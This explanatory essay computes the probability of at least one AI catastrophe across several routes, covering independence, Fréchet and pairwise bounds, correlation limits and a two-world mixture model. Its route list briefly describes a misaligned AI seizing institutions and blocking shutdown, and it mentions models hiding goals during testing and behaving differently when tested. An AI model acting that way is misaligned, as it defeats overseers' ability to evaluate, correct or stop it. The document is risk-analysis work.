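# The Probability of at Least One AI Catastrophe When Its Routes Are Independent or Correlated

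## Routes to an AI catastrophe and the chance that at least one occurs

Advanced artificial intelligence could lead to a catastrophe in several ways. People could use AI systems to make weapons, the systems could pursue goals that their developers never intended, or societies could hand over so many decisions to machines that they lose the means to take those decisions back. Researchers often estimate the probability of one of these dangers at a time, but assessing the overall danger requires the probability that at least one of them occurs. That probability depends on how likely each danger is and on whether the dangers tend to occur together, make one another less likely, or are independent.

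A *route* is one distinct way in which AI could lead to a catastrophe. For the purposes of probability it is an event, which within a given period either occurs or does not. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by what causes them: people who misuse AI, systems whose goals diverge from human intentions (misalignment), and the combined effects of many systems on economies and institutions (systemic risk). Five routes that fit their scheme are:

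1. An AI system whose goals conflict with human interests seizes control of vital institutions and prevents people from shutting it down.
2. A small group uses AI to design a dangerous pathogen and releases it.
3. Attackers use AI-written malware to disable power grids and financial systems across much of the world.
4. A government or company uses its control of the most capable systems to set up a regime that nobody can remove.
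5. Governments, firms and individuals delegate more and more decisions to AI until people have no practical way of reversing course.

Few real disasters would fit only one of these descriptions. Grey and Segerie note that misuse can cause misalignment if someone corrupts a system's training, and that competitive pressure makes every kind of failure more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that the routes they distinguish "need not be independent, mutually exclusive, or equally likely", and all three qualifications affect how to calculate the chance that at least one route occurs.

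### Why a probability needs an outcome and a period

A probability of "AI catastrophe" means little without a definition of catastrophe and a time period. California's law on the most advanced AI models, Senate Bill 53, concerns events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for harms that reach about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, and from which humanity can still recover. They call a harm existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. A cyberattack that costs a country's banks $2 billion would meet the Californian threshold but fall far short of Grey and Segerie's. An analyst could therefore give the cyberattack route a high probability under one definition and a tiny one under the other,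 without changing any beliefs about the world.

The probability of a catastrophe depends just as much on the period it covers. A constant chance of 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty. Jackson and colleagues therefore describe the useful output of a risk model as the probability that a system exceeds a specific harm threshold within a set period. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, as summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, gives an estimate of this kind, a 5% probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070.

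Probability estimates for different routes can be combined directly only if they cover the same period and use the same definition of catastrophe, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. For example, adding a ten-year probability of a pandemic to a hundred-year probability of loss of control does not give the probability of at least one catastrophe over either period.

### Union, intersection and independence

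Let A be the pathogen route and B the cyberattack route. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% probability over the chosen period, so P(A) = P(B) = 0.1. This *route probability*, which statisticians call a marginal probability, is the chance of one route considered by itself, averaged over all the ways the world might be.

The event that both routes occur is their *intersection*, written A ∩ B. The event that at least one occurs is their *union*, written A ∪ B, and it includes the case where both do. *Total risk* is the probability of the union of all the routes under consideration. For two routes,

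P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B).

The subtraction is necessary because adding P(A) to P(B) counts the worlds with both disasters twice.

*Conditional probability*, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the worlds where B occurs. It equals P(A ∩ B) / P(B). Two events A and B are *independent* if learning that B occurred does not change the probability of A, so that P(A | B) = P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives P(A ∩ B) = P(A) × P(B), the definition on the textbook page *Independence*.

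Suppose the period could turn out in 1,000 equally likely ways, or worlds. The pathogen route and the cyberattack route each occur in 100 of them, so each has a 10% probability in every case below. If the routes are independent, one in ten of the cyberattack worlds also has the pathogen. Then 10 worlds have both disasters and 190 have at least one, so total risk is 19%. If 50 worlds have both, the chance of the pathogen given the cyberattack is 50%, but only 150 worlds have at least one disaster, so total risk is 15%. This is *positive dependence*, in which routes occur together, or stay absent together, more often than independence implies. Under *negative dependence*, routes occur together less often than independence implies. If no world has both disasters, 200 worlds have one, and total risk is 20%.

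The teaching page *Independence of Events* warns against confusing independent events with mutually exclusive ones, as people do in everyday speech. Two mutually exclusive events with positive probability are strongly dependent, because learning that one has occurred drops the probability of the other to zero.

With more than two routes, checking that every pair is independent is not enough to show that all the routes are independent together. Full independence requires that learning whether any of the routes occur leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. For example, two fair coin tosses can produce three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Any two of these events are independent, but at least one of the three always happens, because two tails match. If the three events were fully independent, each with probability one half, there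 would be a one-in-eight chance that none happened. A modeller who correctly finds that every pair of routes is independent could therefore still miscalculate the probability that at least one occurs.

### Models that need every condition and models that need only one

A route usually consists of several steps, and risk models differ in how they combine them. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions to hold at once, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. The disaster is at most as likely as the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as likely as the most likely condition in a disjunctive model.

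Carlsmith's report makes a conjunctive argument, with six claims that must all be true for the catastrophe to occur, and multiplies through to reach his 5%. The Alignment Newsletter calls the result a lower bound, because the six claims together carry a fair number of assumptions and a catastrophe could also occur without satisfying all of them. Other writers treat the danger as disjunctive, meaning that any one of many routes could lead to catastrophe.

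The probability of an event depends more on the probabilities of its parts than on whether it is conjunctive or disjunctive. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* gives the example of a conjunctive event that needs ten conditions, each with a probability of 99%. If the conditions are independent, the event is still about 90% likely. A disjunctive event with ten independent alternatives at 0.1% each has a probability of about 1%.

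Realistic models combine both forms. In the simplest combination, a disaster happens if A and B are both true, or if C is true. Engineers draw such structures as fault trees, diagrams that branch down from the disaster through AND and OR gates to the events that could cause it. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of catastrophic failure in nuclear power plants.

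*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for catastrophe from superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions near the top must all hold: an AI can improve itself to superintelligence, someone builds an AI capable of starting that process, containment fails, human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting unsafely. Lower in the tree are alternatives, such as whether the starting AI has a novel design, emulates a whole human brain, or is of some other type. The brain emulation branch again requires several steps to all succeed, because a brain must be scanned, the scan translated into digital form, and the result simulated.

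The choice of gate can affect the result more than the input probabilities do. Two independent failures at 10% each give 1% through an AND gate and 19% through an OR gate. Barrett and Baum mark some gates in their account of safety measures "AND/OR?" because they did not know which was right, and suggest that a modeller could assign a probability to each possibility. At even odds, the example above comes to 10%. Their text is similarly unclear elsewhere. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they describe the AI's gaining the upper hand as requiring growth *and* a lack of containment.

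One route is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the top gate of the fault tree is an OR. A route may depend on many steps all occurring, but its probability already accounts for them.

### The independence formula

Adding up the routes and then correcting for every overlap becomes tedious once there are more than two or three. It is easier to work out the chance that nothing happens. At least one route occurs unless every route fails to occur, so

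total risk = 1 − P(no route occurs).

If A and B are independent, their non-occurrences are independent as well. The chance of neither is 1 − P(A ∪ B), which is 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A)P(B), and this factorises into (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)). The same step works for a third route and for each one after it. With n independent routes whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ,

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

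where ∏ stands for the product over all the routes.

If each of the five routes listed earlier has a 10% probability and the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 41%. The 10% is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not a forecast.

Adding the five probabilities would have given 50%, which is too high because addition counts a world with two disasters twice. Under independence, exactly one route occurs in about 33% of worlds, exactly two in about 7%, and three or more in just under 1%. The textbook page *The Union Bound and Extension* explains that the sum is the expected number of events that occur. The five routes therefore produce an average of half a catastrophe per world. Under independence, 41% of worlds have at least one catastrophe, and those worlds have roughly 1.2 on average.

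The formula behaves quite differently as the number and size of the routes change.

| Routes | Probability of each | Sum | Total risk if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 50% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 200% | 88% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 30%, 10%, 5%, 4%, 1% | 50% | 43% |

With twenty routes at 10% each, the probabilities add up to 2, which is the expected number of catastrophes per world but can't be a probability. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 88%. This is why a long list of moderately likely dangers can seem to make disaster almost certain.

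If five routes each have a 1% chance of occurring, adding the chances gives a total risk of 5%, and assuming independence gives about 4.9%. The totals are close because, under independence, each of the ten pairs of routes has only a 0.01% chance of both occurring, so addition double-counts very little. Dependence still matters when the routes are rare. If the five routes always occurred together, the total risk would be 1%.

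### The relabelling error

Using the formula requires deciding how finely to divide the routes to catastrophe, and published overviews divide them differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys a number of these overviews and reports schemes with two, three and four categories. One scheme separates accidents and misuse from misaligned AI, while another lists malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. An analyst who assumed independence and gave every category a 10% probability, whatever the scheme, would get a total risk of 19% with two categories, 27% with three and 34% with four, even though all three schemes describe the same world.

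The mistake is easiest to see with a single route. Suppose that takeover by a misaligned system has a probability of 10%. Someone then splits it into takeover by a system that hid its goals during testing and takeover by a system whose goals changed after its release, and gives each the full 10%. The formula now gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, even though the danger is the same. A valid split has to preserve the original 10%. If the two versions cannot both occur, their probabilities might be 6% and 4%. If they are independent and equally likely, each should have about 5.1%. Splitting the same danger into five versions at 10% each would raise the total to 41%, as in the five-route example.

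The online essay *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly overestimating each item in a long list can greatly overestimate the total. If twenty independent routes each have a 1% probability, the total risk is 18%. An analyst who overestimates each by two percentage points, at 3%, gets 46%. Conjunctive arguments can err in the opposite direction. If a catastrophe requires six conditions, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is 53%. Estimating each at 80% lowers the result to 26%. The essay calls this underestimation the multiple-stage fallacy.

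A reply to the essay contains the beginnings of a remedy. A careful disjunctive argument, the commenter writes, claims that A is moderately likely and that *even if A isn't true*, B is moderately likely. In symbols,

total risk = 1 − P(not A₁) × P(not A₂ | not A₁) × P(not A₃ | neither A₁ nor A₂) × …

Calculating the total from each route's probability given that the earlier routes did not occur is correct whether or not the routes are independent. It also avoids counting one route twice under different names. If a route with a 10% probability is listed twice, the second listing has zero probability once the first has not occurred, so the total stays at 10%. But these conditional probabilities are harder to judge. For the fifth route, a forecaster has to estimate how dangerous the world would still be after escaping four particular catastrophes, which few people have practice in doing.

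Existing catalogues of risk also make poor lists of routes. Jackson and colleagues observe that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of dangers that researchers have described, contains many overlapping entries. Grey and Segerie report that it draws on over 1,600 documented risks, many of which do not fit cleanly into any single category. Entering such a catalogue into the independence formula would give a total close to 100% for almost any set of probabilities.

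Even if the list is sound and the five routes are distinct events, the 41% depends on independence, which the route probabilities do not establish. Five events can occur or fail to occur in 32 combinations, and it takes 31 numbers to fix the probabilities of all of them. The route probabilities supply five, and assuming independence fills in the other 26 without any evidence about them. Jackson and colleagues find that most models of single scenarios also treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For instance, a system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too. Five routes at 10% each give a 41% chance of at least one catastrophe if they are independent, but without that assumption the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

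## The lowest and highest total risk that the separate probabilities allow

The total risk must be between 10% and 50%, however the routes depend on one another. If each of the five routes occurs in 100 of 1,000 equally likely worlds, at least 100 worlds have a catastrophe, because the pathogen alone occurs in 100. At most 500 do, because adding 100 five times counts every world with a catastrophe at least once.

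The reasoning works for any list of routes. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ,

max pᵢ ≤ total risk ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ).

The lowest possible total risk is the largest single route probability. The highest is the sum of all the route probabilities, or 100% if the sum is larger than that.

A catastrophe occurs whenever any route does, so the total risk is at least the probability of the most likely route. For the upper bound, let N be the number of routes that occur in a given world, and let an indicator equal 1 in worlds with at least one catastrophe and 0 in the rest. The indicator never exceeds N, so its average over all worlds, which is the total risk, cannot exceed the average of N. The average of N is the sum of the route probabilities.

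Statisticians call these limits the *Fréchet bounds*, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, trace the upper bound to George Boole's work of 1854. Boros, in *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*, credits both bounds to Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, and describes them as sharp. A bound is sharp if some possible arrangement of the events reaches it, so it can't be improved without more information.

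### Arrangements that reach each bound

Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds* has a simple picture for finding such arrangements. A point is picked at random on a line from 0 to 1, with every point equally likely. Each event is a stretch of the line and occurs if the point lands in it, so the length of the stretch is the event's probability. Sliding the stretches along the line gives different arrangements. The blog post uses the picture to find the chance that two events both occur, but it also works for total risk, which is the length of line covered by at least one stretch.

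Suppose each of five routes to catastrophe has a 10% probability. Total risk is lowest, at 10%, when the routes overlap completely, so that either all five occur or none does. It is highest, at 50%, when no two routes can occur together. If the separate probabilities add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable, but the routes can still cover every possible outcome between them, so the highest total risk is 100%.

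The same construction works when the routes differ in probability. Suppose four routes have probabilities of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%. If all the stretches start at 0, the longest contains the other three and total risk is 20%. Out of 1,000 worlds, 100 have only the 20% route, 50 have two routes, 30 have three and 20 have all four. If the stretches are laid end to end, they cover 37% of the line, which is then the total risk. If the routes are independent, total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 33%.

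Every total between the bounds is possible. Suppose a biased coin decides whether the routes overlap as much or as little as possible. Each route keeps its probability whichever way the coin falls, and total risk is a weighted average of the two extremes. For the five routes, maximum overlap 23% of the time gives a total of about 41%, the same as independence, although the routes are far from independent. *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) proves that such mixtures account for every possible form of dependence between two routes. Three or more routes can depend on each other in many other ways.

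| Routes | Lowest total | Total if independent | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 10% | 10% | 41% | 50% |
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% | 20% | 33% | 37% |
| 30%, 10%, 5%, 4%, 1% | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| 5 at 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20 at 5% | 5% | 64% | 100% |

If the separate probabilities add up to less than 100%, the gap between the lowest and highest total risk is the sum of every probability except the largest. Dependence between routes therefore matters little when one route accounts for most of the risk. For example, with one route at 45% and four at 1.25% each, the total risk is between 45% and 50%, however the routes depend on one another. Dependence matters most when many routes have similar probabilities.

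The total risk under independence is usually much closer to the highest possible total than to the lowest. Ramachandra and Natarajan discuss a known result that the highest total is never more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the independence figure. Twenty routes at 5% each come close to that limit, with a highest total of 100% and an independence figure of 64%. The lowest total has no comparable limit. For the same twenty routes it is 5%, about a thirteenth of the independence figure, and for n equally likely routes the ratio of the independence figure to the lowest total approaches n as their probability shrinks. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore underestimate total risk by a modest factor or overestimate it by a very large one.

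The bounds can also be calculated when the route probabilities are uncertain, because raising a route's probability never lowers either bound. If each of the five routes could have a probability anywhere from 5% to 15%, total risk could be anywhere from 5% to 75%.

### Maximal positive dependence and the correlation coefficient

The nested arrangement has *maximal positive dependence*, which means that a less likely route occurs only in worlds where every more likely route also occurs. The routes always occur together if they have the same probability, but not if their probabilities differ. For example, a route at 20% must occur without a route at 5% in at least 15% of worlds, however closely related their causes are.

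This creates a problem for the usual measure of dependence, the correlation coefficient. For two events A and B it is

ρ = (P(A ∩ B) − P(A)P(B)) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))).

The correlation coefficient is zero if the events are independent and 1 if they occur in exactly the same worlds, which requires them to have the same probability. If A has a probability of 20% and B of 5%, they overlap in at most 5% of worlds. The coefficient's numerator, the probability of both events minus the product of their separate probabilities, is then at most 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Its denominator is about 0.087, so the coefficient cannot exceed 0.46. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a paper on investment, contains a proof of the general formula for this ceiling. At a correlation of 0.46, the total risk from the two routes is 20%, the lowest it can be, even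 though 0.46 may look like a moderate correlation.

Ignoring the ceiling leads to impossible results. An analyst who enters a correlation of 1 for these two routes gets a 9.7% chance that both occur, almost twice the probability of B, and a total risk of 15%, less than the probability of A alone. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two events have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a correlation of −1 produces a probability of −12.3% that both occur. The correlation between those events can only lie between −0.327 and 0.763. The paper's method replaces any correlation outside the possible range with the nearest Fréchet bound, and it also accepts ranges as inputs. If one event has a probability between 20% and 30%, another has a probability between 45% and 50%, and their correlation is between −0.2 and 0.4,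 the chance of both lies between 5% and 24%.

The same correlation coefficient can also represent quite different degrees of clustering. If two routes each have a 20% probability, a correlation of 0.46 gives a total risk of about 29%, roughly midway between 20% under maximal positive dependence and 36% under independence.

Negative correlations are even easier to misread. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) gives −p/(1 − p) as the lowest possible correlation between two events with the same probability p, for p up to one half. That is −0.11 for two routes at 10% and −0.01 for two at 1%. If the five 10% routes were mutually exclusive, every correlation between them would be −0.11, which looks like hardly any dependence, but total risk would be 50% instead of the 41% under independence.

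Some measures of dependence adjust for the range that the separate probabilities allow. *A subcopula characterization of dependence for the Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution* (2024) defines one that equals 1 whenever two events overlap as much as their probabilities allow. *Multivariate distributions with fixed marginals and correlations* (Huber and Marić, 2013) places each pair of variables on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two Fréchet extremes and calls the top of the scale "maximal correlation". The same term also refers to the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi measure, which is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming two variables. For two events, that measure equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation coefficient.

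### When independence gives the highest possible total

Forecasters may know the direction of dependence without knowing its strength. Suppose that avoiding some of the routes never makes any other route more likely. The previous section wrote the chance of avoiding every route as a product, P(not A₁) × P(not A₂ | not A₁) × …, which is exact under any dependence. On this assumption each factor is at least as large as the unconditional chance of avoiding that route, so

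P(no route occurs) ≥ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Total risk is therefore at most what the independence formula gives. Statisticians call the condition positive lower orthant dependence: for any group of routes, the chance of avoiding all of them is at least the product of the chances of avoiding each one. This condition narrows the range for the five-route example from 10–50% to 10–41%.

Structural engineers have used this range for decades. A series system, like a chain, fails if any one of its parts fails, so its failure probability, like total risk, is the chance that at least one of several events happens. Cornell (1967), in *Bounds on the Reliability of Structural Systems*, put this probability between that of the most likely failure mode and what it would be if the modes were independent. Cornell thought many civil engineering cases were probably nearer to perfect dependence than to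 independence. *Reliability of Structures and Structural Systems* gives the same two limits and calls the assumption of independent member failures extremely conservative, meaning it makes structures look much less safe than they are.

Engineers have a physical reason to expect failures of a structure's members to be positively dependent, because one load acts on many members at once. A claim that the routes to AI catastrophe are positively dependent needs its own evidence. Shared causes could make several routes likely together, but one catastrophe could also prevent another.

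With more than two routes, total risk can be higher than under independence even if every pair of routes tends to occur together. For example, suppose that, out of 1,000 worlds, all five routes occur in 15 and each route occurs alone in 85 others. Each route then has a probability of 10%. Every pair occurs together in 15 worlds, against 10 under independence, and all five occur together far more often than they would under independence. But 15 + 5 × 85 = 440 worlds have at least one catastrophe, so total risk is 44%, compared with 41% under independence. The independent figure is a ceiling on total risk only if all the routes are absent together at least as often as they would be under independence, and here they are all absent in 560 worlds instead of about 590.

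For two routes, A and B, the chance that neither leads to catastrophe is 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A ∩ B). If P(A) and P(B) are fixed, any increase in the chance that both do raises the chance that neither does by the same amount.

### What the overlap between pairs adds

Knowing how often pairs of routes occur together can narrow the range considerably. Suppose each pair of the five routes occurs together in 5% of worlds, so that if one route occurs, any other has a 50% chance of occurring. The correlation in each pair is then 0.44.

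The pathogen contributes 10% to the total risk. Half of the cyberattack worlds already have the pathogen, so the cyberattack adds at most 5%. Each of the other three routes also overlaps with the pathogen in 5% of worlds, so each adds at most 5%. Total risk is therefore at most 10% + 4 × 5%, or 30%.

The general version is the Hunter–Worsley bound, which Hunter published in 1976 and Worsley in 1982. It equals the sum of the route probabilities minus the overlaps along the links of a tree, a network that connects all the routes without forming a loop. The tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest bound. Here any tree has four links, each with a 5% overlap, so the bound is 50% − 20% = 30%.

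The lower bound is due to Dawson and Sankoff, who published it in 1967. Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara (2000), in *A lower bound on the probability of a finite union of events*, state it in terms of two sums. S₁ is the sum of the route probabilities, and S₂ is the sum of the probabilities that each pair occurs together. In the equivalent form that Boros gives,

total risk ≥ 2S₁/(i + 1) − 2S₂/(i(i + 1)),

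where i is 1 plus the whole-number part of 2S₂/S₁. There are ten pairs at 5% each, so S₁ and S₂ are both 0.5 and i is 3. The bound is 0.5/2 − 0.5/6, or 16.7%.

A scoring rule explains why the formula works. Each world gets half a point for every route that occurs in it and loses a sixth of a point for every pair of those routes. A world without a catastrophe scores 0, a world with one route scores 1/2, and a world with two scores 5/6. Three or four routes score exactly 1, and five score 5/6. Since no world scores more than 1 and worlds without a catastrophe score 0, the average score, 16.7%, cannot exceed total risk. The best weights depend on how many routes tend to occur together, which is why i depends on the ratio of S₂ to S₁. A simpler inequality, usually called Bonferroni's, gives a lower bound of S₁ − S₂, which is zero here.

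Both ends of the range are possible. Take 600 equally likely worlds, so that each route occurs in 60 and each pair in 30.

- For the lowest total, give each of the ten possible trios of routes 10 worlds of its own. Each route belongs to six trios and each pair to three, so the numbers fit. Only 100 worlds have a catastrophe, which is 16.7%.
- For the highest total, let all five routes occur together in 30 worlds, and let each route occur alone in 30 others. Then 180 worlds have a catastrophe, or 30%.

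Any trio occurs in 10 worlds in the low-risk arrangement and in 30 worlds in the high-risk one. So with the pairwise overlaps fixed, more three-way overlap goes with *more* total risk. In the high-risk arrangement, the overlaps among all ten pairs fall in the same few worlds, so each route occurs alone in more worlds.

Four of the ten overlaps are enough to lower the upper bound, if they connect all five routes. If a forecaster were confident only that the pathogen occurs together with each of the other four routes in at least 5% of worlds, total risk could be no higher than 30%. Ramachandra and Natarajan cite a proof that the Hunter–Worsley figure is the exact maximum when only minimum values are known for the pairwise overlaps.

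When the overlaps are exact values and differ from pair to pair, the Hunter–Worsley bound can be too high. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example of four events with probabilities of 35%, 19%, 13% and 20% and small overlaps. The best tree gives an upper bound of 80%, but the highest total that the overlaps allow is 78.4%.

Lower bounds improve if they use more detail about how the events overlap. Kuai and colleagues developed a bound that uses each event's total overlap with the others, and compared it with the Dawson–Sankoff bound on four artificial systems of six or seven events. The true probability of at least one event ranged from 67% to 97%. The Dawson–Sankoff bound was 6 to 10 percentage points too low, and theirs was 5 to 8 points too low. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, in *On Bounding the Union Probability*, later used the probability that both events in each pair happen, and matched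 the true value in all four systems. In two other systems, with four events each, even the best possible lower bound from pairs was 2 to 3 points below the true value.

### Why pairwise correlations do not settle the total

Even when every pairwise correlation is known exactly, the total risk can still have a wide range of possible values. Suppose three events each have a probability of 50% and every pair is independent. The first event is that one fair coin lands heads, and the second is that another does. The third event can be defined in any of three ways.

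| Third event | Chance that any given pair occurs | Chance that all three occur | Chance that at least one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of the first two occurs | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| A third, independent coin lands heads | 25% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Both of the first two occur, or neither | 25% | 25% | 100% |

If the third event is that exactly one coin lands heads, its probability is 50%, because it happens on heads–tails and tails–heads. Learning that the first coin landed heads leaves it at 50%, because the second coin is still equally likely to land either way. The same holds for every other pair of events. Two tails is the only outcome in which none of the three events happens, so the chance of at least one is 75%. If the third event is instead that the coins match, as in the previous section's example, at least one event is certain. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that the probabilist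 William Feller credited Sergei Bernstein with one of the earliest examples of this kind.

All three cases have the same route probabilities and zero correlation between every pair of routes. By inclusion-exclusion, the total risk is the sum of the three probabilities, minus the three pairwise overlaps, plus the chance that all three events occur, or 150% − 75% + P(all three). Only the last term varies between the cases, and information about pairs cannot determine it.

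Ramachandra and Natarajan worked out the highest total risk for any number of events when every pair is independent. It is the sum of the probabilities minus the largest probability times the sum of the others, or 100% if that is lower. For the five routes it is 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 46%. The Dawson–Sankoff formula gives a lowest total of 40%, which can be reached when, out of 1,000 worlds, 300 have a catastrophe by one route and 100 by two. Knowing that every pair is independent therefore narrows the range from 10–50% to 40–46%.

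The range widens quickly as the routes become more likely. If the five routes each had a 30% probability and every pair was independent, total risk could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, compared with 83% under full independence. Pairwise information is most useful when the routes are unlikely and nearly independent, because three-way overlaps are then too rare to change the total much. *System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning* (Ditlevsen, 1982) reported a similar pattern for structures, with the available bounds very narrow when the structure was highly reliable and most correlations between the safety margins of its failure modes were below about 0.5.

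A linear program gives the best possible bounds on the total risk from any set of pairwise probabilities. Its unknowns are the probabilities of every combination of routes, and it finds the largest or smallest total risk that agrees with the known figures. Yang and colleagues found a smaller program that gives the best possible bounds for up to seven routes and valid but possibly wider bounds for more. For twenty routes, it has 3,441 unknowns, while the full program has more than a million.

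The program may also have no solution, because judgments about pairs of routes can each seem reasonable and still contradict one another. A forecaster might say that the takeover and regime routes always occur together, that the regime and cyberattack routes always occur together, and that the takeover and cyberattack routes are independent. If each route has a probability of 10%, these three statements can't all be true. Contradictions among many weaker judgments are harder to spot. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that nobody knows an efficient general method for checking whether a set of pairwise probabilities is possible.

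## Shared causes and the claim that risk gathers in bad worlds

A *shared cause* is a condition that raises or lowers the probability of several routes to an AI catastrophe at once, much as the beams of a building tend to fail together because one load acts on all of them. Writers on AI risk most often name four shared causes. Fast capability growth gives developers and governments less time to prepare for any of the routes. When models are so opaque that even their developers cannot reliably interpret their inner workings, people guarding against misuse can miss a dangerous skill, and people guarding against takeover can miss a dangerous goal. Competitive pressure pushes companies and countries to release systems before they finish testing them. Weak oversight leaves nobody with both the knowledge and the authority to intervene, whichever route is under way.

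AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), calling the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge". It also reports that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Evaluators who can't trust their tests know less about both whether a model would help an attacker and whether it would resist its operators.

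Sienicki and Sienicki describe four pathways (autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment) and write a schematic risk score for each. Capability, access to outside systems and the weakness of safeguards enter all four scores. They don't calibrate the scores, so this overlap shows where dependence could come from but not how strong it is. They also warn that AI that speeds up AI research could improve evaluation and defence as well as capability, so its net effect on risk is uncertain.

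A cause makes routes dependent only if it could have turned out differently. The EA Forum's page *Existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a condition can fit that definition without making routes dependent. Suppose competition between AI companies is equally fierce in every possible world. This competition raises the probability of each route, and a sensible forecaster's 10% already accounts for it. But a forecaster who learns that one route has occurred learns nothing new about competition, so the probabilities of the other routes don't change.

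The causes that matter for dependence are therefore the ones a forecaster is unsure about, such as how hard it is to give AI systems safe goals. *Success without dignity* treats it as plausible that this problem is easy, trivial or nonexistent for systems of roughly human level, and also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard". The arithmetic below is the same whether the cause is still undecided or already settled but unknown to the forecaster.

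### The two-world model

Suppose the world is in one of two states. With probability w it is a *bad world*, in which the shared causes have turned out badly and every route is much more likely than average. Otherwise it is a good world. Within each state the routes are independent. If B is the total risk in the bad world and G is the total risk in the good world, then

total risk = wB + (1 − w)G.

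Let route i have probability bᵢ in the bad world and gᵢ in the good world. The independence formula gives B = 1 − ∏(1 − bᵢ) and G = 1 − ∏(1 − gᵢ), and the route probability is the average of the two:

pᵢ = wbᵢ + (1 − w)gᵢ.

This last equation keeps comparisons fair by holding the route probabilities fixed, so a less likely bad world must be a more dangerous one.

If each of the five routes has a 10% overall probability and we assume at first that good worlds are perfectly safe, then all the risk is in the bad world. In that world, each route must have a probability of 10% divided by w, where w is the probability of the bad world.

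| Chance of a bad world (w) | Each route in the bad world | Total risk in the bad world (B) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 41% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% | 67.2% | 33.6% |
| 20% | 50% | 96.9% | 19.4% |
| 12.5% | 80% | 99.97% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

When w is 100%, there is only one kind of world, and the total equals the figure for independent routes. When w is 10%, the five routes always occur together, and the total equals the lower Fréchet bound. w cannot be smaller than that, because no route can be more than 100% likely in the bad world.

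With w at 20%, 200 of 1,000 worlds are bad. About 194 of them have at least one catastrophe, and the other six or so avoid all five routes by chance. If the pathogen route occurs, the world must be bad, so the probability of each remaining route rises from 10% to 50%. An average of 0.5 routes occur per world in every row of the table, so when fewer worlds have a catastrophe, more routes occur in each of those worlds on average. Worlds with a catastrophe average 1.2 routes under independence and 2.6 when w is 20%.

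Each pair of routes then occurs together in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of worlds. That overlap alone is consistent with any probability of at least one catastrophe from 16.7% to 30%. The two-world model gives a single figure near the bottom of that range because it also fixes how often three, four and five routes occur together.

Models of this kind are standard in other fields. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) defines a Bernoulli mixture model for loans, in which borrowers default independently given the state of certain common economic factors. A recession raises every borrower's chance of default, so lenders who ignored it would badly misjudge how many loans could fail at once. The two-world model is a mixture model with a single factor that takes two values.

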